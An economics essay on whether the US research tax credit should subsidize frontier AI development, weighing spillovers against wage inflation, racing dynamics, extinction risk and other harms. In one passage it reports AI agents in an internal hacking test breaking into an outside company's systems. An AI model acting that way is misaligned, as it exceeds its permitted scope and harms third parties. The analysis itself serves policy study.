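Extra research spending is worth less if part of it only makes the same research more expensive. Goolsbee (1998) pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending is salaries and that the number of scientists changes slowly. When the American government spent more on research, scientists' pay rose significantly, particularly in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high. If that applied here, the $3.1 billion of extra spending would buy $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion of research at the old prices.

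The split depends on which side of the market is less flexible:

share of the subsidy that raises pay = D ÷ (D + S)

When pay rises by 1%, companies want D% less research labor and S% more people become available. If D is 1 and S is 0.25, 80% of the subsidy goes into pay, so a 5.5% subsidy raises pay by 4.4% and the amount of research by 1.1%. For the company that spends $57 billion, if we treat everything it buys like labor, about $2.5 billion of the extra $3.1 billion goes to higher prices and only $0.6 billion to more research. An economist looking at its accounts would still see spending rise by 5.5% and report an elasticity of 1.

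Goolsbee studied direct government spending, and the evidence on tax breaks is less clear. The Congressional Research Service warns that the credit may work mainly as a wage subsidy, because wages made up 70% of qualifying expenses in 2014. But a study of 20 countries, described on VoxEU, found no evidence of an effect on wages. Companies that received tax relief did more research, rather than just paying more for the same amount.

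Both findings can be right. A machine-tool company that hires five more engineers barely affects what engineers earn. Defense was different because the government was the main buyer of a small group's skills. Frontier AI looks more like defense, since a handful of companies compete for people who have trained very large models. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had reason to exaggerate a rival's offers, and few researchers can have received one that large, but companies don't bid like this when they can easily hire someone else.

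The same reasoning applies to anything else a developer needs more of quickly. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Prices for ordinary memory chips rose steeply from late 2025 as manufacturers moved production to the kind that AI processors use. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The auction that sets these payments hit a price cap of about $329 per megawatt-day in July 2025, up from about $29 two auctions earlier, and data center growth was a major cause.

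The research credit had little to do with these increases, but they suggest what happens in the short run when more money enters these markets. If every developer gets 5.5% off its rent for computing, and the number of chips available this year is fixed, developers bid up the rent, and chip makers and cloud providers keep much of the subsidy.

Higher prices also affect those who don't receive the credit. Goolsbee argues that government funding raises scientists' pay everywhere, which crowds out research at firms that get no support. A loss-making AI company can't use the credit right away, as a profitable rival can, but it must pay the same going rate for researchers. Universities must also pay that rate, from smaller budgets.

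Large companies may even want researchers' pay to rise. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American data from 1929 to 2020, argues that established firms recruit researchers partly to make them more expensive for potential competitors, and that this works best when researchers are scarce. A tax credit on wages would make the tactic cheaper. It is unknown whether AI developers hire for this reason, and the wish to build a better model would explain most of their hiring.

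### Whether supply catches up

Defenders of the credit can reply that high prices increase supply, which brings prices back down. High pay attracts people into the field, and high chip prices lead manufacturers to build factories. In the formula, S starts small and grows, so less of the subsidy goes into pay and more into research. If S rises from 0.25 to 2, the share that raises pay falls from 80% to a third.

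How quickly this happens depends on institutions that the credit doesn't change. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that the way universities are organized limits how far the supply of scientists responds, and he proposes programs to train more of them. A doctorate takes about five years, though physicists and software engineers can move into AI sooner. Power plants and chip factories also take several years to build. This delay is tolerable if the credit is permanent, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants the credit to speed up research during the present boom.

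### Whether smaller developers need the money

The argument that AI developers already have ample capital is weakest for those that investors have overlooked. The British firms that responded so strongly were small, and the effect was largest in industries where firms tend to be short of finance. Appelt and colleagues also find a larger response in groups of younger firms. A start-up with a promising training method and six months of cash may well do more research because of a tax break.

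This evidence supports a different tax break from the American one. A small British company that made a loss could exchange its tax relief for a cash payment, whereas most American developers in the same position have to wait until they owe tax. The American credit therefore goes first to the companies with the weakest measured response. Helping small developers might not do more for everyone else, though, because small firms' research tends to produce fewer spillovers.

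### Whether the enthusiasm will last

Investors could also change their minds. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that in Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the large data-center companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. In their latest quarter, five of the largest companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in. They have borrowed to keep spending, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the same five, which include Oracle, issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months.

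If money became scarce, more projects would be borderline, and a 5.5% discount would lead more of them to go ahead. An elasticity measured during a boom could therefore be too low for leaner years, which is a fair reason not to judge a permanent credit by one very good year.

But the credit would be unreliable support in a slump, because its base would still reflect the earlier, higher spending. If a company that has been spending a steady $57 billion a year on research cuts that by 30%, to $40 billion, its credit falls by 60%, from about $3.1 billion to about $1.3 billion. If it also stops making a profit, it may have to wait to use the smaller credit.

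## Putting a price on the harms

For a company the size of Meta, the research credit probably leads to at most a few billion dollars of extra research. That research could still be a bad use of public money if it does enough harm to outsiders, and estimates of its social return leave harm out. Some harms, such as higher electricity bills, have a market price. The worst harm, an AI system killing everyone or nearly everyone, does not, so economists value it using what people pay to avoid smaller risks of death.

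### What a small chance of catastrophe costs

US agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million. The figure is based on what people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, not on what a person would pay to avoid certain death. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in wages for a job that lowers their chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

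In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. The cost shrinks in proportion to the risk, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the country costs $3.4 billion. A break-even calculation can compare such amounts with the benefits of the credit.

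A developer has far less at stake. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing everything costs its shareholders $10 billion as investors. That is about 1/3,400 of the cost to Americans as a whole.

The weak point is the probability. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These are opinions about something with no precedent, and an estimate that is ten times too high makes the price ten times too high.

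### How much risk faster growth could justify

AI might also make people much richer, which could justify some risk. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, examines how much. In its simplest model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

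One more year of AI gives people 10% more consumption in every future year, but also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. The expected loss is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption for every future year. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12% and society should switch the AI off at once.

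As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and the loss catches up with the gain. Society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. How soon the left-hand side rises from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as now, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people consume 57% more than now and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

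Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and chose them to show how the trade-off works. The model can't settle much by itself, because its result depends on these guesses. With γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. The best policy also differs between people. Someone poor gains more from extra consumption, and so has more reason to gamble, than someone who already lives well.

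### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and faces the whole risk at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
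| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or more, because well-being then has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and Jones's numbers, a year of life today is worth 6 units of well-being and the ceiling is 7. Unlimited wealth would be worth a one-in-seven risk if well-being would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth would deliver half the gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is one in 14, the 7.1% in the table.

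Longer lives have no such ceiling. The model discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for deaths, so a future of unchanging well-being counts as 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about as much as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 25%.

Giving more weight to the future also doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because more generations would enjoy the longer lives.

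This is a serious argument against slowing AI down, since delay would also lead to deaths. But the model assumes the medical gains, and halving the death rate means people live to 200 on average. It also compares AI now with no AI ever, although a slower developer would still deliver the cures later. Jones says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. A forum post that extends his work, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of a pause. After its author corrected an error in the code, the results showed that some pauses would be worthwhile.

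The harm from a delay is easier to judge in lives. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, each month of delay means 125,000 more deaths. In a country of 340 million, a one-month delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Jones's models treat extinction as equal to the same expected number of separate deaths, but many people think it is worse and would accept a longer delay.

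### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that powerful AI will arrive and estimates how much society should spend to make it safer. His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years and that spending can remove up to half of that risk. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. If a life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output on safety every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

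| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of national output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future generations count as much as people alive now, with lives worth twice as much | 29.5% |

These shares are enormous, but they fall to zero quite suddenly if safety spending works badly. By Jones's approximation, it is worth spending something only if

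effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

In the baseline, effectiveness is 0.5, the spending period is ten years, and people would pay 0.6 of a year's income to eliminate the removable risk. The product of these three numbers is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national output, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

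Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. Jones also draws a comparison with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in the face of a death rate of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

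The end of the paper is more relevant to the research credit. Jones writes there that AI developers' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Governments couldn't use his model to set the rate of such a tax, because he estimates the value of removing an existing risk, not the harm from one more dollar of research. Nobody has measured how much an extra $1 billion of frontier research adds to the risk.

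### When a better technology calls for more patience

Delay also gives people time to find out whether the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. They start with a 20% chance that the new technology will turn out to be very harmful. If it is, people find out after 20 years on average. The harm in each industry that uses it is then between one and five times the industry's output, and half of those industries can't switch back.

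Each year without bad news lowers the 20% chance a little, to about 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. Society does best by switching over the least dangerous industries first and the rest as the chance falls.

Surprisingly, a new technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. By the paper's formula, an industry where a disaster would cost three times output should wait about 35 years in the first case and 48 in the second.

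There are two reasons to wait before adopting a more capable technology. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when its benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, most of their value lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little of it. But if the possible damage in an industry is smaller than the industry's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that would correct this is the expected damage that they leave to others:

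tax = chance of disaster × arrival rate × chance of being stuck × uncovered damage ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If the uncovered damage equals an industry's output and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the tax starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.014, or about 36% of the industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, it falls to 15%. Taxing every industry at the same rate works badly if the companies that could do the most public damage would suffer least themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from disinformation. For such cases, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

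The 40 and 60 years depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, to allow for harms short of extinction. They also assume that people learn about the dangers at the same pace however many industries use the technology. If people instead discover the dangers mainly by using it, they learn less when adoption is slow, which strengthens the case for trying it early in a few places.

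### Whether research or use does the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman's tax falls on the hospital or bank that adopts AI, while the research credit goes to the company that develops it. If all the harm came from the use of AI, withdrawing the credit would be a poorly targeted remedy, because it would discourage the research behind both safe and dangerous uses.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which grows with every gain in capability. If developers make the same gains more slowly, they prolong the first danger without reducing the second. Slowing down by itself can therefore increase the risk, and it helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time. Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive their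 work is.

Some frontier research may also make safety research easier. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Researchers can't study how a capable system deceives people without a capable system. This is a good reason not to treat every dollar of frontier research as harmful, though we can't tell from it how much of the research helps.

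Events in 2026 suggest that AI research can cause harm before a company releases a product. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking skills. One of the models in the test was still unreleased. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that models from Anthropic and other developers were also involved in cyber incidents.

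The intrusions did far less damage than the economists' models consider, and they are weak evidence about the chance of extinction. But they harmed an outside company during development, the stage that the research credit subsidizes. The wages of the staff who build and run such tests would presumably qualify for the credit.

### The developers' own calls to slow down

In July of the same year, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement urging the US government to help create the technical and political means to control the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask for a pause. The signatories held differing views. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

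In August, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the growth of its models. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard.

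Amodei went further on November 30. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards first, while smaller research projects continued. Amodei also called for federal legislation because he didn't think voluntary measures would bind everyone.

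Skeptics suspect a commercial motive. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. A slowdown would save developers billions in training costs, and the accompanying regulation would hurt their cheaper open-weight and Chinese rivals. Anthropic went public only 11 days before Amodei's November essay.

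The delays are better evidence than the statements, because a company that waits while its rivals carry on may lose customers. None of this establishes how large the danger is, but it makes it odd for the government to pay developers, even slightly, to go faster.

### The racing externality

Executives who think the pace is dangerous mostly don't slow down because, according to the July statement, every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that moves faster pushes its rivals to spend less time and money on safety, and a catastrophe would hurt people who own no share in any of these companies. Because of this racing externality, the race adds danger as well as wasting money, which was the only harm in the earlier example of two developers.

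*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In its starting numbers, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the transition at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the developers could bind themselves to a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

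Part of the gap arises because a catastrophe caused by one developer would ruin all three, and each counts only its own loss. At racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. A developer deciding alone counts a third of that, about 0.028. This is still more than the 0.0025 it would lose by being paid a month later, so it would wait if waiting did not also risk losing the market to a rival.

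Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The 75% is one group's judgment, and he chose the strength of the competition so that the model would produce the racing speed he had assumed. When he lowers the 75% to 25%, competition for the market accounts for 44% of the extra risk on average, down from 65%. The common rule isn't ideal for society either, because it ignores both customers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt.

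A laboratory experiment gives the theory some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices were linked to their position in the race, not to the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. A game is very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the finding suggests that a subsidy that helps one developer pull ahead could make the others less careful.

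The effect of subsidizing every developer is less obvious. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each company more resources always speeds up the arrival of human-level AI, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. More money can lower the risk when there are few competitors, because companies spend some of it on safety, but it raises the risk once there are more than a certain number. Nobody knows whether the present industry exceeds that number, so the racing argument doesn't automatically count against the credit.

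Their model also explains how executives can warn about AI while investing billions in it. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win, even if it would prefer that nobody raced. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that, by the same logic, a company can sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

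Secrecy makes the race worse. In Gan's model, developers that publish every finding immediately slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. The decline in publishing, which reduces AI's spillovers, may therefore also make AI more dangerous, although open publication helps foreign rivals catch up.

### What customers and courts already make developers pay

Developers bear some of the cost of unsafe products. A bank that builds a service on an AI model will lose money if the model misbehaves, so it will pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that this gives the developer a reason to invest in safety, and that competition among business customers generally increases the investment. Regulators can increase this investment further with fines, which cost the public nothing but may slow adoption, or with subsidies, which encourage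 both safety and adoption but need public money.

Customers won't pay to protect strangers, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images that people make of someone without consent. The harm falls on the victim, who is neither the developer nor the customer. The report adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace.

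Liability law already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, because the people they injure can sue. A corrective tax should therefore equal only the harm that the company doesn't already expect to pay for. If a cyberattack does $10 billion of damage and the developer expects to pay $4 billion of it in court, the uncovered harm is $6 billion, and a tax on the full $10 billion would discourage too much research.

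But a court can't collect more than a company owns. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage will pay at most a tenth of it, and after an extinction no one would be left to bring a claim. Liability therefore works better for moderate harms than for extinction, which dominates Jones's calculations.

### Displaced workers

Job losses are much more likely than extinction, but their cost is easy to overstate. The cost to society is the worker's idle time and wasted skills, not the whole lost wage. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year with software that does the same job for $50,000. If the worker immediately finds another job that is just as productive, society gains $10,000 a year. If finding that job takes a year, society has spent $50,000 on software and produced no more than before, and it needs five more years of $10,000 savings to make up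 for that.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worry most about this kind of automation, which is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. It displaces as many workers as a much better machine would, but creates too little wealth to generate many new jobs. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Chatbots may affect employment differently from factory robots, since they often help with part of a job and leave the rest to the worker.

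Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that companies automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers need time to change occupations, and they can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Companies automate for profit and overlook that this cuts workers' incomes just when they can least afford it. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government that can't fully support these workers should tax automation to slow it down while they adjust.

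The proposed tax would fall on the companies that replace workers. Ending the research credit would address job losses much less directly, because the same AI model can help a nurse and replace a translator. Lost jobs are a better argument for taxing certain uses of AI, or for supporting the people who lose work, than for taxing the research.

### Misuse

Criminals can use AI to write convincing scams and find weaknesses in software. People reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. If frontier AI raised those losses by a hypothetical 10%, the increase would be about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly 1% of the $183 billion that American users gain from chatbots.

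That comparison understates AI's possible harms in some ways. Many victims never report a crime, the sum leaves out harassment and fake images, and a single attack on a hospital system or a power grid could cost more than a year of ordinary fraud. AI researchers worry most that AI could help people develop biological weapons, which could cause the kind of losses that Jones tries to value.

It overstates the harm in other ways. Stolen money is a loss to the victim but not to society as a whole. Society loses the effort that people put into stealing and into guarding against theft. Software companies can also use AI to find weaknesses before criminals do.

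Quick imitation makes the spillovers from frontier AI research large, but it also gives criminals the same abilities sooner. A subsidy for the research speeds up both the spillovers and the criminals' access. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how they use it.

### Electricity prices near data centers

Higher electricity bills are the most certain of these costs. The independent monitor of the grid operator PJM attributed $9.3 billion of the payments from PJM's 2024 capacity auction to existing and expected data centers. PJM serves about 67 million people, so this comes to nearly $140 per person for one year, though businesses pay part of it. The 2025 auction reached its price cap.

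Most of that money goes to the owners of existing power plants. Households lose what the owners gain, which may be unfair but isn't the kind of negative externality that justifies a corrective tax. The costs to society as a whole are the extra pollution, the greater danger of blackouts, and the new plants and power lines to the extent that data centers don't pay for them.

The research credit has little to do with data centers' effect on electricity bills. Besides supporting research, data centers run ordinary websites and serve AI customers, and a chip uses the same electricity whether or not its owner claims the credit. Utility regulators can charge data centers directly for the lines and plants they need. Meta's claim for the chips in its data centers would be an exception, because if it succeeds, the government would pay part of the cost of the machines that push up the bills.

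## Combining benefits and harms into one judgement

A single sum can combine what frontier AI research gives other people with what it costs them. For each dollar of research, in today's money,

right subsidy = b − m − h

Here b is the benefit to others, m is the profit that the research takes from rivals (business stealing), and h is the expected harm to others that the company won't have to pay for. If the sum is negative, the government should tax the research instead of subsidizing it.

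The rule makes a company stop adding research where society would want it to. With a subsidy of s, each dollar of research costs the company 1 − s dollars, so it keeps spending until the last dollar earns it only that much. Society would want it to stop when the last dollar's total return, which is the company's own gain plus b − m − h, is exactly $1. Both conditions hold at the same level of spending only if s equals b − m − h.

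### Putting numbers into the rule

The firm-level estimates give b and m for typical research. Each dollar of research brings other firms about 54 cents a year and takes about 10 cents a year from rivals. Suppose both amounts shrink by 10% a year as the knowledge ages, and future money is discounted by 5% a year. *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies* (Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva, 2022) uses the same two rates. The 54 cents a year is then worth 0.54 ÷ 0.15 = $3.60 today, and the 10 cents about $0.70.

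The expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If AI killed all 330 million Americans, the loss at $13 million a life would be about $4.3 quadrillion. If $3 billion of research raises the probability of that outcome by one in 100,000, the expected harm is $43 billion, or $14.30 per dollar of research. For research that makes AI safer, h is negative and the right subsidy rises.

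| Assumptions, per $1 of research | b | m | h | Right subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical past research that harms nobody | $3.60 | $0.70 | $0 | $2.90 |
| Half the benefit goes abroad and doesn't count, rivals lose twice as much, and there is a little misuse | $1.80 | $1.40 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| More chips for a known method, bought during a race | $0.40 | $1.40 | $0.10 | −$1.10 |
| Typical research that also adds the one-in-100,000 risk | $3.60 | $0.70 | $14.30 | −$11.40 |

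Only the benefit and business-stealing figures in the first row are based on measurements. The second and third rows are guesses about what frontier AI might look like, and nobody knows whether the risk estimate in the fourth is close to correct.

When the right subsidy is $2.90 for a dollar of research, more than the research itself costs, companies are currently doing far too little research of that kind. If they did more, they would use up the best projects, b would fall, and so would the right subsidy. The sign of the right subsidy matters most for judging the research credit, because the credit adds only about 5.5 cents to each extra dollar of research. The credit is too small in the first two rows, and in the last two it encourages research that should be discouraged.

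Someone who can't decide between the first and fourth rows can weight each by the probability that it is right. If the first has an 80% chance of being right and the fourth has a 20% chance, the expected harm is about $2.90 and the right subsidy is close to zero.

### How much added risk cancels the benefit

The rule can also run backward, to find the risk at which the credit stops paying. At an elasticity of 1, the credit leads a company of Meta's size to do about $3 billion of extra research a year. If each dollar brings others $3 after business stealing, the gain is $9 billion. Then

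break-even risk = gain ÷ loss

If a disaster would cost the world a year's output, taken here as $115 trillion, the credit does more harm than good when the extra research raises the chance of that disaster by more than about one in 13,000. For a disaster that killed every American, a loss valued at $4.3 quadrillion, this break-even risk is about one in 480,000. With Jones's $10 million a life and 340 million people, it is one in 380,000. Counting people in other countries would lower the break-even risk further.

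The size of the company's response hardly affects this verdict. At the elasticity of 0.3 estimated for large firms, the credit brings in only $0.9 billion of research, but the benefit and the added risk both shrink to 30% of what they were, so whichever was larger remains larger. The only difference is that the cost of raising the tax money takes a larger share of the smaller gain.

No experiment could distinguish a risk of one in 480,000 from one in 48 million, so the calculation can't settle the dispute by itself. It also assumes that the research adds a new risk, when the research more likely makes a dangerous system arrive sooner. If frontier developers together spent $300 billion a year on research and progress were proportional to spending, an extra $3 billion would speed up progress by 1% of a year, or about four days.

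The credit fails this test if four more days of preparation would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 480,000. If preparation lowers the risk at a steady rate, that is about 0.02 percentage points over a full year, or a fiftieth of the risk if the chance of extinction is 1%. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk should conclude that the credit fails by a wide margin.

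But the test pairs the harms of a very powerful technology with the benefits of ordinary research. If AI is capable enough to kill everyone, it may also be capable enough to cure many diseases. In the earlier example, where AI halves the number of American deaths, having it four days sooner saves about 15,000 lives. At $13 million each, those lives are worth $195 billion, more than 20 times the $9 billion. A year of preparation would then have to lower the risk by nearly half a percentage point for the credit to fail the test. So the result depends on how much safety researchers would achieve with more time and how much good the finished technology would do, which the spillover estimates don't measure.

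Matt Clancy (2023) makes a similar calculation for a different danger in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether faster science is still worthwhile if it lets terrorists engineer viruses sooner. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Science stops being worthwhile if the new dangers raise everyone's yearly chance of death by about 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points, roughly equivalent to a plague that kills half of humanity every 320 years.

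To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast catastrophic risks. About half were relevant experts, and the rest were "superforecasters," people with a strong record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an increase in risk of 0.002 percentage points a year, and the experts' imply 0.04. On either estimate, the benefits of science easily outweigh the harms.

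The result is less secure once Clancy adds extinction risk, because the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' forecasts should oppose faster science if they think humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of today's well-being. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters. He leaves out the risks of AI because companies outside academic science drive its progress, so his estimates can't be used to set h for a frontier developer. They still suggest that ordinary disasters rarely outweigh the benefits of research, and that the disagreement is mostly about extinction.

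### Two problems and two instruments

Many economists would object to putting h in the formula for a research subsidy, because they see spillovers and harms as separate problems. They would have the government subsidize the research for its spillovers and deal with the harms through a corrective tax, liability or regulation. An article in the environmental magazine *Grist* calls it a fundamental principle of economics that two market failures require two policy instruments, and cites studies finding that a carbon price combined with research support costs less than either one alone. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) likewise recommends a portfolio of policies, because pollution and underinvestment in new technology make each other worse.

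Adding a charge for expected harm to the subsidy can change how a company does its research as well as how much it does. For example, a project might give other firms $30 worth of knowledge but expose strangers to $20 of expected harm because thieves could steal the model. Better security would cost $5 and remove the danger. A single subsidy of $10, the benefit minus the harm, gives the developer no reason to buy the security. With a $30 subsidy and a $20 charge for the danger, the developer spends $5 on security to avoid the charge, and society is $15 better off.

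This advantage disappears if the developer can reduce the harm only by doing less research. A $30 subsidy combined with an unavoidable $20 charge has the same effect as a $10 subsidy. The objection is therefore strong for harms like theft and careless testing, which a company can reduce without cutting back its research. It is much weaker for the danger that capable AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, since that depends mainly on how fast the research goes.

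### Clean and dirty research

The best-known model of the two-instrument approach is about climate change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use clean inputs, such as solar power, or dirty ones, such as coal. Scientists choose which kind of technology to improve. An inventor earns the profits for one period, and after that anyone can build on the invention for free.

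Scientists work on the technology they expect to be more profitable. Dirty technology starts out more advanced and has the larger market, so they keep improving it, and it pulls further ahead. Dirty production also damages the environment, and without government action the damage eventually passes a threshold and becomes a disaster.

The best policy combines a tax on dirty production with a subsidy for clean research. (A further subsidy corrects for the high prices that patent holders charge.) The tax reduces pollution now, and the research subsidy reduces later pollution by moving scientists into clean technology. A carbon tax alone could do both, but it would usually have to be higher and would cut people's consumption more than necessary. If clean inputs can easily replace dirty ones, the research subsidy can be temporary, because scientists stay in clean technology once it has overtaken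 dirty technology. Delay makes the switch harder because clean technology falls further behind every year.

Older climate models took the path of technology as given, so the best policy in them was simply an emissions tax that rose over time, according to the review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022). Including the choice between clean and dirty research creates a role for a research subsidy.

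This model supports the research credit less than it seems to, because its subsidy goes only to clean research. A credit at the same rate for clean and dirty research would leave scientists' choice between them unchanged, and because the model has a fixed number of scientists, it wouldn't increase the total amount of research either. The American research credit applies equally to all kinds of AI research, and there is no tax on the dirty kind to offset it.

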